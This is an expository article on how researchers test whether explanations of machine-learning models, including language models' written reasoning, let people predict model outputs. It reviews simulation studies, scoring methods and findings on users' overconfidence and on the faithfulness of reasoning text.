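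### How the test works

In forward simulation, users study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its output on a new input. For the pneumonia model, users might read about a 70-year-old with a rapid heart rate and no asthma, then predict whether the model puts this patient's risk of death above or below 10%.

In counterfactual simulation, users see an input and the model's output, then predict the output after a stated change. For example, if the model estimates an 8% risk for a patient with asthma, the user might predict whether deleting the asthma entry would raise the estimate above 10%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this method to evaluate language models' explanations.

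Counterfactual simulation is closer to causal understanding than forward simulation is, since it concerns the effects of changes. It also seems harder. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe an earlier experiment in which users took longer to answer counterfactual questions than forward ones, found them more difficult and got fewer right.

Both versions need a comparison without explanations, because people learn a lot from examples alone. Researchers can give explanations to only one of two groups, or test the same people before and after they see explanations.

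In a prediction test, the explanation must not contain the answer. A LIME explanation usually displays the probability that the model assigned to each outcome, so a user who sees it can read off the prediction. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases the explanations covered. In Hase and Bansal's own forward test, the questions were about different cases from those explained. In their counterfactual test, the explanations covered only the original input.

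Users can also predict a model's outputs well by knowing the subject instead of the model. One model Hase and Bansal studied classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and is right 81% of the time. A reader who classifies every review correctly and assumes the model does too would predict 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each kind of review, which reduces this strategy's accuracy to 50%. They also required an answer to every question, so that an explanation method could not score well because users skipped the cases it didn't cover.

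### Scoring

Suppose that two groups each answer 40 questions with two possible answers. The group without explanations gets 60% right and the group with explanations gets 75% right. Someone who knew nothing would get about half right by guessing, so the raw percentages overstate what both groups know. The usual correction is

corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

where p is the proportion of correct answers and g is the proportion expected from guessing. With g = 0.5, the scores become 20% and 50%.

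| Invented figures | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Corrected for guessing | 20% | 50% |
| Answers known | 8 | 20 |
| Minutes taken, including reading | 10 | 20 |
| Answers known per minute | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Mean satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The correction assumes that people either know an answer or pick one at random. On that assumption, members of the first group knew 8 answers on average, guessed the other 32, and got 16 of those guesses right. The assumption fails for people with false beliefs. A user who is sure that asthma raises the pneumonia model's score will get the asthma questions wrong every time and may end up with a negative corrected score.

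A single person's score is also noisy. Someone who guesses on all 40 questions has about a 13% chance of getting at least 24 right, so researchers need many people, many questions or both.

The lower rows of the table cover the rest of causability's definition. Accuracy measures effectiveness in ISO's strict sense, which is what users achieve. Time measures efficiency. In this example, the explanations doubled the time but more than doubled the number of known answers. Only satisfaction requires a questionnaire. The "specified level" of understanding would be a pass mark.

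Measuring how long users take can detect difficulty that measuring accuracy alone would miss. Warren and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers made a system's rules more and more complex. Users took longer and found the task harder, but their accuracy barely changed.

### Five explanation methods

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten of the others again with a different method and data set, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. Besides the film-review model, they used a model that predicts from census-style records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

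In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new cases again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output on altered versions of up to 32 cases, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Half of the alterations left the output unchanged.

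The researchers compared five methods. LIME scores each input's contribution. Anchor gives a rule, and any input that meets the rule will probably get the same prediction. Prototype is a model that classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples and shows the user the closest one. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that leads to the opposite prediction. Composite combines the other four.

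| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Average accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

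The first two columns and the last two split the same answers in different ways. Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant. LIME helped people predict the income model's output, and Prototype helped them answer counterfactual questions. Correcting for guessing doubles LIME's gain to about 22 points.

Even these two results are shaky. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for Prototype's from about 1 to 18. The table also contains 20 comparisons, so on average one would reach significance even if no method had any effect. The experiment was too small to show that the other methods don't work, but none of them produced a detectable improvement, even though the participants were students with some technical training.

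Two of the film reviews suggest why explanations succeed or fail. In one, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as favourable. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the mention of a funny moment. LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive scores and "sucks" a small negative one, so users could infer that the output would stay the same. With LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six answers were correct, up from three of six.

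The other review called a film "bittersweet", and the model rated it as favourable. Anchor's rule consisted of that one word. The altered version had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with other changes, and the model rated it as unfavourable. Anchor's rule could not help users predict this because it covered only reviews containing "bittersweet". LIME gave all its chosen words tiny scores, which wrongly suggested that changing them would make no difference. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct. To answer counterfactual questions, users need to know what the output depends on, and they can't learn this from a condition that is merely sufficient for it.

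Later researchers have reused the forward test. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), users studied 20 reviews with the outputs of a model that flags unusual ones. They then predicted its outputs on ten more, first without explanations and then with them. Explanations did not improve their predictions, which were already good enough from the examples alone to leave little room for improvement.

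*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a cheaper test that replaces human participants with a trained program. The paper compares the programs' forward-simulation results with those of Hase and Bansal's participants. If a program fails with a given explanation, developers have a reason to drop that explanation before they recruit anyone. Success shows only that the explanation contains useful information, which a person may still be unable to extract.

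### A game-playing agent

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built their explanations from a causal graph. Their agent had learned by trial and reward to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The researchers drew the graph to show how the agent's actions affect the game. For example, the number of supply depots the agent builds affects how many army units it has, which affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys. A program then estimated the size of each effect from records of the agent's training.

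Users could ask why the agent did something or why it did not do something else. To keep the answers short, the program gave only the action's immediate effect and the final goal. For example, its answer to why the agent had not built barracks was that supply depots were more desirable because the agent needed more of them to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. One group watched the game without explanations. Another learned which variable each action was likely to increase. The third received causal explanations, and the fourth received more detailed causal explanations. After five clips with explanations, participants watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They got two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

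| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 53% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 63% |
| Causal, ordinary | 10.90 | 68% |

The percentages come from a second analysis in which the researchers gave no points for "I don't know". A participant who always chose "I don't know" would have scored 8 in the original analysis, almost as much as the group without explanations.

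Participants did better with ordinary causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). Results with the detailed explanations did not differ significantly from those with any other kind. Four of the eight clips required participants to combine causal chains from different earlier clips, and they did only slightly worse on these. This is better evidence of understanding than success on familiar situations, which people might have remembered.

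### "If" and "because"

A counterfactual explanation directly answers one what-if question, so it might improve people's predictions more than an explanation that only names a cause, but few developers have tested whether it does. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any user testing.

Warren and colleagues tested the idea with SafeLimit, a simulated app that classifies people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach is full. The 127 participants first predicted the app's output for 40 people. After each prediction, they saw the right answer with one of three texts:

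- **Counterfactual:** a sentence with "if", telling them that 3 units instead of 4 would have put John under the limit.
- **Causal:** "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units."
- **Control:** "John is over the limit."

Participants then predicted the output for 40 other people without feedback or explanations. Across both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant (p = 0.003). If the questions had only two possible answers, the scores corrected for guessing would be about 27%, 23% and 18%, but participants could also choose "don't know".

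The differences are small given how much more information the counterfactual sentence contains. Readers can learn from it that John's limit lies between 3 and 4 units, while the causal sentence leaves open whether 3 units would also have been too many. The counterfactual sentence is the more causal of the two by James Woodward's standard, on which a causal explanation lets people answer what-if questions.

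Participants predicted more accurately when a question directed their attention to gender or a full stomach, which have two values each, than to weight, time or units. They improved between rounds only on gender and a full stomach. This improvement did not depend on which text they had seen, so it probably came from practice.

Most adults know something about alcohol, and experiments published in 2023 measured how much such knowledge affects how well people predict an app's outputs. About half of the 177 participants in the first experiment saw SafeLimit, the alcohol app. The others saw ChemSafe, which supposedly judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same numbers and logic as SafeLimit but changed the labels, for example from units of alcohol to pH. Participants predicted 66% of the alcohol app's outputs and 56% of the chemical app's, or 32% and 12% after correction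 for guessing. For both apps, they rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted no better with them. Everyone in this experiment received explanations, so it doesn't show how much either kind helped.

In a second experiment, 173 other people imagined themselves in each case and said whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Here the counterfactual explanations did bring people's choices closer to the app's outputs (p ≈ 0.03). But people did better with counterfactual explanations on eight of the 16 cases and with causal ones on six.

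### What people read into an explanation

Researchers can also grade users on questions other than what a model will output. *ProtoTS* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that forecasts electricity demand by combining typical daily curves, such as one for summer and one for holidays. The researchers showed 24 users forecasts and explanations from this model and two others, and asked them which season the forecast day was in and whether it fell on a weekend, on a public holiday or during the Spring Festival. Each of these four questions had one correct answer.

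Users answered 77% of the questions correctly with ProtoTS, and 64% and 62% with the other models. Blind guessing would yield about 46%, since the season question has three options and the others have two. Users inferred the inputs from the output, which is the reverse of a simulation test. The results show that they could match a demand curve to its circumstances, but not that they could predict how the forecast would change if, say, the temperature rose. The published results don't include a group that saw forecasts without explanations. Someone who knows that air conditioning raises daytime demand might recognise a summer day from the forecast alone.

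A user can read an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion it does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation, a feature attribution, showed how much each of six inputs had raised or lowered an applicant's score. All nine understood that a negative contribution meant the input had lowered the score, but four also took it to show how the score would change if the input increased. One said of three negative contributions, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

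A small invented example shows why this fails. Suppose a model adds up its inputs, and each input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution | Effect of adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | +2 | 7 | 10 | −6 | Score rises by 2 |
| Late payments | −3 | 4 | 2 | −6 | Score falls by 3 |

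Both inputs contribute −6. The applicant's credit history is shorter than average, and longer histories raise the model's output. The applicant also has more late payments than average, which lower the output. Following the interviewee's rule would lead the applicant to make more late payments. The contribution compares the applicant's current value with a reference point. Predicting what happens when that value changes requires the weight, which the attribution does not show.

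In a more complex model, even knowing an input's weight would not be enough to predict how changing the input affects the output, because the effect can change direction. One interviewee noticed that the applicant's number of loans was at the peak of its curve, so either more or fewer loans would lower the score.

The interviewees made similar mistakes with other explanations. Seven of the nine assumed that the inputs mentioned in a counterfactual explanation were the most important for the original score. All nine assumed that a curve showing how the score would change for one applicant had the same shape for other applicants. Showing them all the explanations side by side did not reliably help. Some used a second explanation to confirm what they wrongly concluded from the first.

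Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, also called Explanation Navigator, that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question, says why and provides one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves. Some received only the explanation and a short note about it, some used the full chatbot, and some used a version that pointed out the explanation's limits but didn't offer another explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

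| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Attributions, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Without the chatbot, people who saw attributions got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but failed to recognise most unanswerable ones. A test with only answerable questions would not have revealed this weakness.

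Part of the chatbot's benefit may come from extra practice. Its users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, and they spent about 16 minutes on the whole study, compared with 10 for people who had only the explanation. They may also have learned that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. But they did better on the answerable questions too, so choosing "cannot tell" more often can't explain the whole benefit.

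### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand the causal mechanisms behind common phenomena. Michael Chromik and colleagues extended the idea to AI in 2021. According to a summary by Xuan and colleagues, Chromik's team found that users generalised from explanations of single predictions to the whole model, and argued that such simplified explanations can lead people to overestimate how well they understand its behaviour.

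If the illusion is common, questionnaires will often give different results from tests. Most of the experiments above included ratings as well as tests, so one can compare the two.

| Comparison | Tested answers | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, income model (Hase and Bansal) | Accuracy up 11.3 points | Highest of five methods (5.36 of 7) |
| Composite, income model (Hase and Bansal) | Accuracy up 0.3 points | Second highest (5.10 of 7) |
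| Causal explanations or none (Madumal and colleagues) | 68% or 53% correct | No significant difference in self-rated understanding |
| Counterfactual or causal (Warren and colleagues) | 63.6% or 61.4%, not significant | Satisfaction 27.8 or 22.8 of 40, significant |
| ProtoTS or the two other models (Peng and colleagues) | 77%, or 64% and 62% | Usability 73, or 30 and 39 of 100 |
| Chatbot or attributions alone (Xuan and colleagues) | 76.0% or 49.3% | No significant difference in ease of understanding |

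Ratings matched test results for LIME and ProtoTS. In the other rows, people either preferred explanations that had not measurably helped them or did not notice that they had learned more. A developer who relied on ratings would have kept the Composite method and might have seen little reason to build the chatbot.

Hase and Bansal also tested whether participants predicted more accurately after explanations they rated highly. After each explanation in the counterfactual test, participants rated how well it showed them "why the system thought what it did", and then predicted the output for the altered case. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income model. These ranges rule out a strong link but not a modest one.

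Warren and colleagues' control group shows another weakness of ratings. Its members were told only that John was over the limit, yet their mean satisfaction was 25.9 out of 40. The group that was also told the reason averaged 22.8, though the difference was not significant. Blackjack players who received no explanations also rated the explanations highly on the System Causability Scale. People may notice that an explanation is inadequate only once they have one to judge.

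Other researchers have found the same split when people use a system's advice. According to Schuff, Adel and Vu's *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2020 that users can prefer and trust a decision aid that leads to worse performance than an alternative. They also found that people's trust did not indicate how well they could predict the system. Warren and colleagues describe a similar result for a simulated app that gives insulin advice to people with diabetes. Users who received rule-based explanations said they understood the app better than users without explanations did, but they predicted its advice no better and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

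Such results may occur because users are rating something too remote from prediction, such as trust or satisfaction. Schuff and colleagues therefore developed a questionnaire about prediction itself. Users rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7.

The researchers first tried it on 200 people, who saw an imaginary system sort coloured shapes into two classes. Some saw few examples or inconsistent ones, which made the system harder to predict. The ratings differed substantially between versions, except between those most similar in predictability. People seem able to judge roughly how much they know when the shapes and classes are meaningless.

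A second group of 200 people studied a program that classifies restaurant reviews by adding up scores for their words. It makes systematic mistakes, such as misreading negations. Participants saw 20 reviews with the program's outputs, predicted its outputs on new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. Some also saw each word's importance as a heatmap or a bar chart, while others saw no explanations. For some of the participants without explanations, the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

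In this study, people's confidence did not track how accurately they predicted the program's output. People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict it than people who saw bar charts, though both displays contained the same information and neither improved predictions. Noise made predictions less accurate, as expected, but did not lower confidence. Schuff and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people may mistake their own ability to tell whether a restaurant review is favourable for knowledge of the program. They had no comparable ability with the coloured shapes.

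The correlation between people's ratings and their accuracy was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Schuff and colleagues nonetheless report that the ratings predict accuracy, using a statistical model that also accounts for trust, time taken and several other factors. In that model, people who felt better able to predict the program were somewhat more accurate, and people who trusted it more were less accurate. People who gave high ratings also tended to trust the program, so these opposite effects may have cancelled out in the simple correlation. That correlation is more relevant than the model's result to a developer who has only the ratings.

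Users might give lower ratings to an explanation that makes them work out a model's behaviour, even if they learn more from it. Schuff and colleagues point to research on university teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

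Users can predict a model's outputs from information the model doesn't use. Suppose the hospital's records also mention inhalers, which are not an input to the pneumonia model. Most patients with inhalers have asthma, so a user who believes that inhalers lower the score will predict well for ordinary patients. But if the testers remove the inhaler from a patient's record and keep the asthma entry, the same user will wrongly predict a higher score.

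Only counterfactual questions can expose this kind of mistake, and only if some of the changes they ask about make no difference to the output. Madumal and colleagues used forward questions, as did Warren and colleagues, who gave people counterfactual explanations but never asked them how the app's output for a given person would change. Hase and Bansal asked about altered inputs, but their altered reviews often differed from the originals by several words, so a correct answer does not show that the user knew which word mattered.

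An explanation can also improve predictions without describing how the model works. Madumal and colleagues drew their causal graph themselves, and it represents the game. Together with the estimated effects, it predicted the agent's actions 94.7% of the time. But the agent's program contains no such graph, and the agent might build supply depots for reasons other than those the explanation gives. Participants learned to predict the agent's actions, but they may not have learned what inside it produced them.

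Simulation tests also cover only causes in the model. This is easy to overlook with SafeLimit because the app's formula approximates what alcohol does in the body, so someone who learns the formula also learns something about drinking. In one version of the 2023 experiments, the researchers separated the app's behavior from the facts about alcohol by reversing every output. The app classified people as under the limit when the formula put them over it, and the explanations were changed to match. They did the same with the chemical app. Participants now predicted the alcohol app less accurately than the chemical one, because their true beliefs about alcohol led them to wrong answers about the app.

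Any user who learned to predict the reversed app's output would have got full marks on a simulation test. If they also trusted the app, they would have believed that drinking less puts a driver over the limit. To test what users understand about alcohol, researchers would have to compare users' answers with blood test results, preferably from people who drank amounts the researchers had assigned.

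## Tests of whether readers can follow a language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. This reasoning reads like a causal account, with words such as "so" and "therefore", and each sentence seems to follow from earlier ones. Heatmaps and rules come from a separate method that examines the model, whereas written reasoning helps produce the answer, because the model generates each new word from the question and everything it has written so far. Each sentence is therefore a possible cause of what the model writes next, and deleting one is an intervention. But a sentence can affect later text in ways that its meaning doesn't reveal, so a reader who checks every line of the arithmetic may still misjudge which lines affected the answer.

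### Which earlier sentence mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify the sentences that influenced a later one. They define influence by deletion. They pick a target sentence, delete one earlier sentence, keep the question and all the other sentences, and have the model write the target again. If its meaning changes, the target depended on the deleted sentence:

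sentence c influences target t if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the question, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The definition excludes the sentence just before the target because the model would write that sentence again if it were removed.

The researchers used two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 15 school mathematics problems that both models solved. They made each model always choose its most likely next word, so that only the deletion could change the text. Another language model rated on a ten-point scale how similar the old and new targets were. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and discarded the rest. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

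The researchers built 50 questions from the results. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence. In one question, the reasoning was about how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week.

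| Option | Sentence, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| A | James is doing sprints |
| B | He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each of 60 m |
| – | I need the total for the week |
| C | Let me break this down step by step |
| D | First, let me understand the components |
| – | He does 3 sprints per session, 3 times a week |
| **Target** | **Each sprint is 60 metres** |
| *Hint: target without the crucial sentence* | *So first, maybe I should find …* |

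The correct answer is C.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered all 50 questions, with bonuses for high scores. On average they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, a difference of two questions out of 50. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific or technical background, frequent use of AI and more time spent on a question made no detectable difference to accuracy.

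The average conceals a large gap between the two models.

| | Correct | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.9% | −5% |
| All questions | 29.0% | 5% |

On the Qwen questions, people did worse than random guessing, which suggests that they had a consistent but often wrong idea of what mattered.

Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the correct answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. The paper gives the accuracy of these shared answers as 42% in its abstract and 40% in its main text. The main text must be right, because 10 correct answers out of 25 is 40% and no whole number of correct answers gives 42%. Random choices would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so it is uncertain whether the majority was doing more than guessing.

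### Problems with the answer key

In the sprint question, the model can still find the 60 metres in the problem after B is deleted, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains that figure. If two sentences contain the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, and a deletion test would then count neither as an influence, even if the model needs one of them.

The same thing may have happened in a question about sheep. Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence that states the ratio. The ratio also appears in the problem and in the sentence just before the target, so the model could do without the sentence they chose. The correct answer was the sentence that says Seattle has 20 sheep. That number also appears elsewhere, yet deleting the sentence made the model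 plan how to find Toulouse's total instead. Redundancy can therefore hide a sentence's influence, but it doesn't always.

A deletion can also change what the model writes next without changing its reasons for the answer. In a question about the price of 16 glasses, the model calculates a total of $64 and then writes a sentence questioning it. The crucial sentence was the model's opening remark, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model states the total instead of questioning it. Most participants chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price, which matters far more to the $64 total.

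Always choosing the most likely word can make such effects look larger than they are. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a 51% chance of coming next and "Therefore" 49%. A deletion that reverses these figures changes the sentence, so it counts as an influence. But a deletion that lowers the chance of "Wait" from 99% to 55% doesn't count, because the sentence stays the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the related point that tests of models' explanations should allow for the same model responding differently to the same input.

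Levy and colleagues asked people what would change if a sentence were missing, and people mostly could not say. This is a real failure of causal understanding, but it concerns the next sentence. Participants might have done better if asked which sentences the final answer depended on. To make the answer key fairer, researchers could delete all copies of a fact together, including the one in the problem, and compare deletions with paraphrases to separate the effects of wording from those of content. They could also sample many continuations and measure how much each change affected the answer as well as the next sentence.

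### Measuring a step's effect on the answer

Later methods meet some of these requirements. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much a step raises the chance that the model will reach the answer it eventually gave:

advantage = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

Each probability is estimated by having the model finish the text 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important, each saying it might have made a mistake. After the first, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. After the second, which questioned the coordinates of a particular point, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

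Du and colleagues count a step as consequential if they are 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only 1.8% of steps in mathematical reasoning from a small version of Qwen3 met this standard.

The researchers then tested whether language models, acting as readers, could find these steps from the text alone. Untrained models did poorly, so the researchers trained some for the task. When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained readers ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. When it led to a correct answer, only 8% to 16% were. Because the probabilities are estimates, even a perfect reader would have scored only about 61% for wrong answers and 72% for correct ones. The trained readers may have succeeded with wrong answers partly because the consequential step was often the one that announced the answer, which is an easy clue.

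Advantage can also miss steps that a solution logically requires. If a model would solve a logic puzzle from any point in its reasoning, every step has an advantage of zero, even the required ones. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know when the outcome became more likely. A reader who wants to know which steps the answer logically depends on needs a different measure.

One candidate is interventional step credit, which Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*. They object to deletion because later sentences may still carry the deleted information, and to regeneration because the model may make up for the loss as it rewrites. Their method changes the model instead of the text:

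1. Stop the reasoning just before the step, and have the model answer immediately.
2. Retrain a copy of the model so that it becomes unlikely to write that step at that point, while keeping its other behaviour as close to the original as possible.
3. Give the copy the same unfinished reasoning and measure how much its confidence in the same answer has changed.

A step's credit is the size of the change in the answer's average log probability per word or word fragment. A large change suggests that the computation that would have produced the step also supports the answer.

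To check the measure, the researchers deleted low-credit steps from 50 correct solutions. The model kept more of its accuracy than when they chose steps using two common alternatives, the model's attention to each step or its uncertainty while writing it. Making a model unlearn a high-credit step also changed its answers more often than making it unlearn a low-credit one. Accuracy on unrelated problems was similar in both cases, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

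The method still assumes that unlearning a sentence suppresses the computation behind it, which is hard to verify. The credit also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a step supported the answer or undermined it. Li and colleagues developed the method to train models to reason more briefly, and neither they nor Du and colleagues tested human readers.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

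Readers may not need to know which sentence mattered if the reasoning lets them predict what the model will do elsewhere. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea, familiar from simulation tests, to explanations in ordinary language. They call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if people can infer from it how the model will answer related questions. Its precision is the share of those inferences that hold:

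precision = inferences that match the model's answers / all inferences the explanation supports

Suppose that a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly.

| Related question | Reader's inference | Model's answer (invented) | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can gulls fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | No |
| Can bats fly? | None | Yes | Not counted |

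The precision is 2/3, or 67%. It would be 100% if the model had answered that penguins can fly. The explanation would then predict the model's answers correctly but still be wrong about birds, so precision concerns causes in the model, not in the world.

A model's explanation can also lead readers to predict its other answers wrongly. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

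On yes-or-no general knowledge questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had precisions of 77% to 84%. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than an explanation written after it. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

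Precision is measured only with explanations, so it does not show whether readers would predict as well without them. Later studies, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had readers predict each answer both without and with the explanation.

### Do models' explanations help people?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions. Participants then predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

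Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but the gain in accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance or to a second look at the question. The rise in confidence is much harder to dismiss, and the accuracy figures do little to justify it.

The participants' comments suggest when explanations help and when they mislead. One explanation mentioned school programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant correctly applied the eligibility condition to a question about whether few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

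When language models made the predictions instead of people, accuracy rose far more, by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from the models answering more often, since they also had to decide whether they could infer the answer at all. The models were also poor substitutes for the participants. On the questions that people answered, a model judge made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found better agreement in 2023, with GPT-4 matching people about as well as people matched each other, but their readers judged what an explanation logically implied, which leaves less room for differences than guessing what a model will do.

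### Do they help other models?

The largest comparison used only models as readers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks included predicting heart disease from a patient's description and choosing whom a car should hit. For most tasks, the related cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answers, and the researchers calculated

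normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' reasoning instead of explanations written for users.

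Explanations could also mislead. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

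Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Gains fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that a model has information about itself that other models lack. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained, so most of it probably came from sensible criteria that any capable model would have suggested.

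Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find their causes. Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones, even on prompts from a source outside their training. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results.

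Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, but none helped it predict the effects of the edits better than it could from the conversation alone. The edited feature and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' output, but an explanation of how they were connected almost never did.

### Causes missing from the text

Sometimes the most important cause of a model's answer is in the prompt, and the reasoning adds little. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model to judge people's conduct in 100 everyday conflicts. Without a hint about the answer, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a hint, only 15% did, and the model almost always gave the suggested answer. A reader of those responses would mostly have been studying arguments that did not affect the answer.

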